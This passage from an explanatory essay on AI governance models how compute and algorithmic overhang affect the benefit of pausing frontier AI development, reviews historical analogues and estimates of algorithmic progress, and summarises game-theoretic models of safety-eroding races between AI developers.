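A pause at month 15 works out differently. By then only 17.3 × (2^(18/12) − 2^(15/12)) ≈ 7.8 units of research remain. When the developer resumes at month 27, its speed is 2^(27/12) ≈ 4.76, so

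17.3 × 4.76 × (2^(*u*/12) − 1) = 7.8

and *u* ≈ 1.6 months. The last 3 months of the takeoff shrink to 1.6, and the end comes 10.6 months late.

The following table compares these results with the two simple models. All figures are in months, for a 12-month pause.

| What happens after the pause | Pause at the start: remaining takeoff | Pause at the start: delay of the end | Pause at month 15: remaining takeoff | Pause at month 15: delay of the end |
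|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at the old rate | 18 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Gan's equations | 11.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Complete catch-up | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Even with complete catch-up, the late pause delays the end of the takeoff by 9 months, because it lasts well beyond when the takeoff would have finished. A pause always postpones a dangerous model if it is in force when that model would have arrived, but an early pause may not if it ends long enough before then for development to catch up.

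The early pause has an advantage, though, because the developer uses up much of its overhang on the less dangerous early stages. By the end it is only 5.2 months behind its original schedule, so it has 5.2 months' worth of extra compute growth and works about 35 percent faster than it would have at the same stage without a pause. The last 3 months of the original takeoff, which contain three quarters of the danger in this scenario, take about 2.2 months, compared with 1.6 months after the pause at month 15.

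Longer pauses delay the end of takeoff by more, but they also make the takeoff shorter. A two-year pause at the start delays the end by 12.5 months and leaves a takeoff of 6.5 months. A three-year pause delays it by 21.6 months and leaves a takeoff of only 3.6 months. The three-year figures are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that compute doubles every six months for three years while nobody is allowed to train a better model.

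The equations may also understate the catch-up, because they account for hardware overhang but not for methods discovered during the pause. Suppose a year of small experiments made each chip four times as useful for research. The developer would resume with 16 times the effective compute and four times the speed, and would finish only about two weeks later than if it had never paused. Whether a pause covers research into methods as well as large training runs could therefore matter as much as how long it lasts.

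### Why a sudden jump may be worse than fast progress

AI could improve by the same amount steadily over two years or in a sudden jump after two years of stagnation. The average speed would be the same, but the jump could be more dangerous because people would have less time with the models that matter most. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments, auditors and standard-setters also need time to prepare.

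A jump also removes chances to stop. A developer that trains a series of slightly better models can cancel the next one after a bad result, but a developer that goes straight to a much larger model may discover the problem only when that model is already running. If a company keeps the same testing schedule after a pause but quadruples the compute from one model to the next, it has fewer results to learn from as it scales up.

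How serious this is depends on when time is gained and lost. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause adds 12 months with early models but shortens takeoff by 6.8 months. For someone who cares only about research time, that pause is still worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months at the start. The pause at month 15 does better on this measure, since it adds 12 months with fairly advanced models and removes 1.4 months later. But it also keeps those models in use for an extra year, which is itself dangerous.

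### When faster catch-up lowers risk

If compute stood still, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only add danger. Gan finds that with an overhang, such a pause can reduce danger. To isolate the effect, he assumes that safety research has no effect on risk. He then compares the state hazard that builds up during the pause with the state hazard that the developer avoids afterwards by spending less time with each more capable model.

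A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait, but the faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201. The pause therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. The early models are much safer than the late ones, so an extra year with them is less dangerous than the few months of exposure to late models that the developer avoids.

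A pause stops lowering the risk as the models get more dangerous. A 12-month pause that begins in month 12.8 breaks even, and any later one raises the risk. By Gan's equations, a pause at month 15 would add about 0.62 of cumulative hazard and avoid about 0.25, raising the probability of catastrophe to roughly 83 percent. With a slower, 36-month takeoff, the break-even point moves to month 30 and the benefit of an early pause shrinks to 2.3 percentage points.

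The result rests on several other assumptions. State hazard has to rise steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous, the pause would raise risk because the process would take 5.2 months longer. The calculation also ends when AI surpasses the top experts, on the assumption that AI still under human control at that stage can help keep its successors safe. If the final models stay dangerous for years, reaching them sooner reduces exposure much less. Compute has to keep growing at the same rate, and the developer has to go back to using half of it for capability research.

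Gan's most disputable assumption is that monthly step hazard is proportional to the developer's speed, which makes total step hazard the same however fast the developer moves. Rushing therefore adds no risk of its own, although that added risk is exactly what people who fear an overhang worry about. Gan acknowledges this and notes that catching up faster could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

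Safety teams can work somewhat faster under pressure, but they eventually start skipping tests, and people cannot double the speed at which they notice and think through an unexpected result. Step hazard per month could therefore rise more than proportionally with speed. Suppose it rises with the square of speed. A developer that moves twice as fast then faces four times the hazard for half the time, which doubles the total. If this rule replaces Gan's and full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the early pause raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause starts to raise risk once hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody has measured that exponent, so the model can't determine whether an overhang makes a pause harmful when safety research achieves nothing.

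### A less useful pause can still be worth having

It is much easier to show that developers would catch up after a pause than that pausing would be dangerous, though critics of a pause often infer the second from the first. In the worked example, a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months, which is a good reason to expect less from an early pause than its length suggests. But the takeoff still ends later, and researchers have the full 12 months to work on safety before it continues.

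Gan's figures allow a rough comparison of the two effects. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent when the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its research compute into safety during the pause, and then follows the original schedule a year late. In a similar case, the pause starts at month 1.5 and the developer then goes back to using half of its enlarged compute for capability research. The probability in that case is 20 percent, so the catch-up somewhat reduces the benefit of the pause but leaves most of it. Gan again assumes that speed carries no extra penalty, so the real loss could be larger.

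To show that a pause is harmful, a critic therefore has to show more than that an overhang exists. They could show, for example, that safety research during the pause would be nearly worthless and that a faster takeoff would be much more dangerous than a slow one. Or they could show that the pause would come so late that existing models would do more harm than the research would prevent. Both situations are possible, but evidence that developers are accumulating chips is not evidence for either. AI Impacts similarly calls the general claim that slowing AI is unsafe because of overhang "far too strong".

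### OpenAI's case for moving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI used the overhang argument to explain why building AGI soon could be safer than building it later. The company argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also expected a slower takeoff to be easier to make safe.

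The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage in which OpenAI distinguishes when AGI arrives (the "timeline") from how fast AI improves after that (the "takeoff"). OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. They expected coordination to be easier if AGI came soon. They also thought less unused compute would have accumulated by then, so takeoff would be slower and researchers would have more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

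The reasoning makes sense if progress towards AGI depends mainly on finding the right methods while chips improve independently. If researchers found the methods in 2025, running the first AGI might take a large share of the world's best chips, so its developer could not quickly make a million copies. If they found the same methods in 2035, a small cluster might be enough to run it. Even so, OpenAI said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

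Critics soon pointed out that OpenAI was helping to create the compute it had described as dangerous. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build chip factories. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024), this sum would be far larger than the entire semiconductor industry at the time. Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, argued that by Altman's own reasoning a year earlier, more compute would make the transition to AGI more dangerous.

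The 2023 passage was about how much compute would be available when AI began to improve quickly. New chip factories would increase that amount even if developers used every chip immediately, so Altman can't be defended by saying that chips in use don't form an overhang. The inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that fear of an overhang guided OpenAI's strategy, but the argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI believed it.

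Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares also criticise the substance of the overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that using every available chip would not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's compute might be clever enough to discover much more efficient algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for improvement in efficiency, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being runs on about as much as a large light bulb. And if training needs far more compute than running the finished model, the end of training frees enough chips to run many copies, so racing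 ahead would produce its own deployment overhang.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people would learn how to build safe AIs from a rapid succession of smarter ones. They think nobody is close to making an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building AIs sooner does not solve that problem. This objection depends on their pessimism about learning from existing models, which many safety researchers do not share. Their point about efficiency is harder to rebut, because it applies even if OpenAI was right about everything else.

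Readers of the LessWrong post argued that an early AGI could still have a large overhang ahead of it, because developers may not yet have spent as much on compute as they could and so could scale up rapidly afterwards. Others replied that Altman probably meant improvements in the chips themselves over many years. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether short timelines reduce the overhang. Another reader observed that short timelines make coordination easier only if companies try to coordinate, and thought that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race instead.

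The argument for hurrying is also weaker than it was in 2023. OpenAI wanted to reach AGI before too many chips existed, but the industry has since bought enormous numbers of them, so much of the compute that could make a takeoff fast is already there. The remaining concern is that still more would be added during a pause, and there are several ways to deal with that.

### Ways to limit the damage

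The most direct remedy is to slow the growth of compute as well as capability. If compute did not grow at all during a 12-month pause, the takeoff would still last 18 months and the pause would produce a full 12 months of delay. If compute doubled once during the pause instead of twice, Gan's equations would give a takeoff of 14.4 months and a delay of 8.4 months. Even a partial limit on chips would therefore recover nearly half of the delay lost to the overhang.

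*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement that begins with the United States and China, includes a limit of this kind. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would auction permits for new computing and robot capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The drawback is that the limit would affect all useful work done with chips, not only the training of dangerous models. It would also have to cover every country with a large supply of chips.

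A limit on new chips does not address the danger of an agreement collapsing after many chips have accumulated. Lifland and colleagues compare this unused compute to "dry tinder" and warn that it could lead to a very fast takeoff. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that their group gives the agreement in its own plan about a 48 percent chance of breaking down or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

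*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes making the build-up reversible. Each side could destroy the compute that the other had added since the agreement, either by using kill switches or by attacking new data centres built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that an attack would not hit the rival's own territory. If this worked, neither side could gain a sudden advantage by leaving the agreement.

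The arrangement would remove an overhang only if somebody used it, and each government would have to accept the loss of very valuable property during a crisis. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes the result as a stalemate in which either country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own. The post also criticises the plan for covering this threat and monitoring in great detail but lacking procedures for making decisions. Lifland and colleagues consider such a mechanism less important for a slowdown in one country, which would be shorter and leave less unused compute.

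Another option is to lift the limit gradually. AI Impacts recommends that anyone designing a ceiling on training compute plan what comes after it, and suggests a ceiling that rises over time or a switch to safety audits of large training runs. Developers could then use the same chips in stages, with time to examine each model before the next.

In Gan's model, such a limit would have to be strict. At full speed, a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much compute, so using 12.5 percent reproduces the original schedule exactly one year late, which Gan calls a replay. This removes the catch-up completely, but only if the developer stays at 12.5 percent throughout the takeoff, when the temptation to use more is greatest. A regulator who enforced only the pause would not achieve this.

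A replay leaves a lot of compute for other purposes. Gan considers a developer that spends a year using all its compute for safety research and then replays the original schedule. If it continues to put all the spare compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent at the productivity he assumes, but its customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the developer instead returns safety research to its usual 5 percent share and gives the rest to customers, the probability is 9 percent and the five-year loss is 4.7 percent. This second option still achieves most of the reduction in risk, though customers lose about half the value of the first two years.

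How a developer uses its compute during the pause also matters. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual when a developer moves its research compute into safety. When the developer uses all of it to serve customers, knowledge still grows at half the usual rate, because the developer learns by observing its models in use. But a rule that compute must go to customers is easier to enforce. Lifland and colleagues think a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of both. They suggest requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities would then pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

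A data centre that serves customers or runs safety experiments during a pause can still train a larger model as soon as the rules allow it, and the income from customers may pay for the next data centre. Moving compute to this work makes a pause more productive, but it prevents a sudden jump in capabilities only if a limit on capability research remains in force afterwards.

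## Evidence on whether overhangs occur

Nobody has paused frontier AI development long enough to see what happens afterwards. The evidence on overhangs comes from other technologies that stopped and restarted, and from measurements of how much AI methods improve without more compute.

### Heninger's search

In 2023 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. For a case to count, something outside the field, such as a war or a ban, had to interrupt a clear trend of improvement. The technology's main input, such as engines for vehicles, had to keep improving during the interruption, and progress afterwards had to be fast enough to return to the old trend. He excluded pauses caused by the difficulty of the next technical step, since a government ban on AI would not work that way.

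Heninger went through several hundred graphs and found no clear example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite reached the pre-war trend before stalling again. Heninger added that few people had spent much money on the record. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

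Other candidates failed for different reasons. Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused and then returned to its trend, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three new features at once. Alcohol was a candidate because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods kept improving. Heninger could not find usable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

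Heninger offered several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that has been banned, and some never come back. A ban also reduces demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly. He still thought an overhang in AI was plausible, but he expected progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate.

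His result is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. Very few of the technologies graphed had gone through a pause that had an outside cause and later ended completely, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. His definition also required a return to the old trend, so it could miss a partial catch-up like the one in Gan's equations.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a more basic objection. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so when that research stops, little builds up that could speed later progress. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier development pauses. If so, most of Heninger's cases are the wrong comparison, and it would be more useful to study activities that stopped while the inputs they depended on kept improving.

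### Nuclear tests, warships and viruses

Nuclear testing is a closer match. The United States and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium from the end of October 1958, but it covered only test explosions, so their laboratories could go on designing weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year:

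| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

The resumption of nuclear testing after the 1958–61 moratorium looks a lot like an overhang. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 244 tests from 1959 to 1962, compared with 210 in the previous four years, even though they tested nothing for two years and eight months of the later period. The bombs were also much bigger. The largest Soviet explosion before the moratorium was about 2.9 megatons, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union set off one of about 50 megatons.

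The burst has other explanations, however. Both countries had hurried to test before the moratorium, which inflated the 1958 figures. By 1962 they had reason to expect another ban (they signed a treaty against atmospheric tests in 1963), so some of that year's tests may reflect fear of another pause more than ideas left over from the moratorium. The number of tests is also a poor guide to how much the weapons improved.

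The Soviet Union was readier to resume testing than the United States. It carried out dozens of tests within two months, while the United States, which had let its preparations lapse, did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A pause can thus erode a country's ability to restart, which gives an advantage to a rival that has quietly kept its own.

Naval building between the world wars is a weaker case. From 1922 to 1936, treaties limited the main naval powers' battleships and aircraft carriers, while aircraft improved greatly. One of Heninger's readers calculated that the US carrier fleet, which began the war with seven large carriers and one small one, had grown more than eightfold by 1945, counting a small carrier as 30 percent of a large one. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great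 powers. He later decided that the figures were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply ships and were in places wrong by a factor of ten.

War explains the growth of the American fleet more simply than the end of the treaty limits does. The limits expired at the end of 1936, but most of the expansion came after the attack on Pearl Harbor five years later. The treaties are better evidence of how people behave under a limit. American designers got more performance out of each ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew from the treaties.

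Gain-of-function research makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious in order to study them. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, it began reviewing risky proposals case by case. Biologists' own halt to some genetic engineering in 1974 was also followed by restrictions, in the form of strict guidelines a year later. These cases support Heninger's point that restrictions rarely disappear completely. The nuclear moratorium is the exception because it ended when one rival broke it, and an international pause on AI could end the same way.

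### How quickly AI methods improve

If governments froze the supply of chips, AI could still advance through better methods. Researchers usually measure these improvements by how fast they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years.

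*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate to argue that limits on chips are not enough. It proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. If the threefold trend continued, the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers could become dangerous. The proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research on AI methods.

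The threefold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same central figure from price data. The price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and about threefold remained after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers find cheaper ways to match a capability level that a model has already reached. Its median across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and its weighted average is 60-fold.

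All these estimates come from years when compute was also growing, so they can't show directly what would happen if it stopped growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

### Whether better methods need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed one algorithmic improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

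Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The most important is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

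A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Much of the progress that looked like a steady supply of new inventions may therefore have come from two inventions whose benefit grew as developers bought more chips. This conclusion depends on extrapolating from very small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not cover the later training stages that produce today's reasoning models.

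*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate what this would mean with compute held constant. Efficiency at a fixed small scale doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year. Most of that gain comes from one change, the switch to the Transformer. At this rate, after three years under a fixed limit on training runs, better methods would make the permitted compute about 7 times as productive, compared with 27 times at the threefold rate. The limit would stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research.

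Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found an even lower rate in a different experiment. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year. Companies could keep cleaning and selecting data during a freeze on chips, but careful selection may help large models less than small ones. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks data is an important part of the explanation, partly because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

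The delay that remains after a pause depends considerably on these rates. In Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period leaves a delay of 5.2 months if only the stock of chips grows. If methods also improve during the pause and make each chip more useful for research by the same factor, the delay is about 3.5 months at Patel and Han's rate, 2.8 months at Forethought's and 1.3 months at the threefold rate. This assumption is likely to overstate catch-up, because a way to train a model with less compute does not necessarily speed up every other kind of research.

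*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a fixed amount of compute limits capability however good the methods become. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute, so better methods can raise capability without limit. The paper instead assumes that better methods help only while *A* is smaller than *T*, so if compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed *T*². With *T* at 100, for example, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvement adds nothing until developers get more compute.

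The same work offers a reason to doubt that a freeze would be so effective. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that suit the chips they had. Past progress can't establish how well this would work, because leading developers have never had to try it.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute that went into the original research on each. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that frontier developers use by the thousand. The same was true under a separate limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concluded that limits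 on compute alone were unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically.

Barnett and Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, because Barnett counted methods that researchers could have discovered with little compute, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to benefit from them. For example, the Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, but most of its benefit appeared only when developers used it in far larger models. A similar discovery during a pause would add to the algorithmic overhang.

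Some useful methods would be hard to identify under a limit on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests in which the improvements that depend on compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. Researchers working under a limit might discard such methods and discover their value only after the limit was lifted. A developer that suddenly had much more compute might then improve its models faster than small experiments had suggested.

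Barnett's own figures are another reason for caution. The published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later full-scale testing. The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If the trend continues, research on a typical new method in 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, so a limit that would have been harmless in 2020 could by then slow research considerably.

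### Chinese developers under chip restrictions

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have had much less compute than their American competitors, so their work is a partial natural experiment in whether people can improve AI methods with limited hardware.

China's record is good evidence that a shortage of chips does not halt research into better AI methods. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. DeepSeek had itself developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, though that share may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett thinks that countries under American export controls probably already have enough hardware to keep improving their methods.

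The Chinese case is much poorer evidence about what would happen in a worldwide freeze. Chinese developers have had fewer chips than they wanted, but their supply has not been frozen, and they could also learn from more advanced American models. Distilling a stronger model can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities and needed only 3 percent as much compute to train. In a worldwide freeze, nobody would have a stronger model to copy or know from others' work which approaches succeed at larger scale.

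The experiment would be more informative if Chinese developers reached important capabilities before anyone else, or if they kept up their pace after losing access to American models. Either result would suggest that they were finding the methods themselves. Falling behind after losing access would suggest that they had relied on progress elsewhere, though the shortage of chips would be hard to rule out as the cause.

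### Telling the two models of resumption apart

The most direct test would be to measure how fast AI progressed after a real pause. If development resumed at its old rate after a 12-month pause, the next six months would bring roughly the progress that forecasters had expected in the six months after the pause began. If development caught up completely, the first large models trained after the pause would be about as capable as forecasters had expected models to be by that date without a pause. Forecasters would have to record the trend before the pause began, because AI was already speeding up research and progress might have accelerated anyway.

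The short delay to Anthropic's next training run is too small to test whether overhangs occur. Its effect would be hard to see in benchmark results, and Anthropic can learn from competitors that did not stop.

Companies could gather more evidence without a general pause. Epoch AI suggests repeating the experiments on individual methods with far more compute, measuring progress in the later stages of training, and observing what happens when researchers run short of compute. A company could also give one team a fixed number of chips for a year, withhold other teams' results from it, and then let it train a model at full scale. If that model matched the company's best, a developer could probably skip a year of larger models and still catch up. If it were about a year behind, the experience of building the models in between would matter more than the chips.

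## How the prize for being first erodes safety

Competition tempts AI developers to skimp on safety to be first, and slowing and centralising development are both meant to weaken that temptation. Researchers have modelled it since at least 2013, but their models conflict on some points that matter for policy, such as whether developers should know how far their rivals have got.

### A race between two teams

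*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

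A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and hostility is 0.5. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.3. Both then score 0.3, and A wins the tie because it is more capable. B could win by cutting its safety slightly, but its AI would then work with a probability of just under 0.3. If B lets A win, A's AI works with a probability of 0.6. B values A's success half as much as its own, so letting A win is worth 0.3 to B, and B has no reason to overtake.

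If A were any safer, B would gain by overtaking it. For example, if A chose 0.7, B could overtake with a safety level of just under 0.4, which is worth more to B than the 0.35 it would get from letting A win. The race therefore ends in disaster 40 percent of the time, although both teams would prefer a safer race.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the hostility between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, where A leads by 0.3, raising hostility from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. If hostility stays at 0.5 and A's lead widens to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

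Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when chance determines the teams' capabilities. If each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 1 | Two teams, hostility 0.5 | Five teams, hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
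| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, if capabilities range up to 4, hostility is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

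In this model, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team has a strong reason to gamble if it knows a rival is close behind, but little reason if it doesn't know its own position. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open about their progress, but the result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the highest score always wins and that teams choose only once, so they can't respond to their rivals.

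### Luck, secrecy and the number of rivals

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the first simplification. They model two states, and the one with the better score is only more likely to win. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99 percent of the time when *m* is 50.

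Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy as long as decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to races in which a small advantage almost settles the outcome.

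They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But public knowledge could also speed up a race, as it did when Sputnik showed Americans that they were narrowly behind in space. These examples make the mechanisms plausible, but a handful of chosen cases can't test the model.

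In another version, the loser's safety level also affects the risk, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the danger. If both contribute equally to the risk and hostility is at its highest, safety can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's safety level affected the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A company that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

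Giving companies more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but the same threshold determines whether it raises or lowers the danger. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources can make AI safer when there are few companies, because they can then put enough into both speed and safety. Taking compute away from a small group of developers could therefore increase the danger.

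A year earlier, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, an unsafe activity threatens all players if it goes past an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Moving from one developer to two creates a race in all these models, but whether five developers are worse than three depends on the model.

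### When rivals can respond to each other

Companies can watch what their rivals do and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The maximum safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If the more advanced firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

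When the risk is constant above the safe level, the outcome depends on four numbers:

- *λ* is the hazard rate above the safe level.
- *g* is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because they do better by racing even when both race. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows down. Between these limits, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

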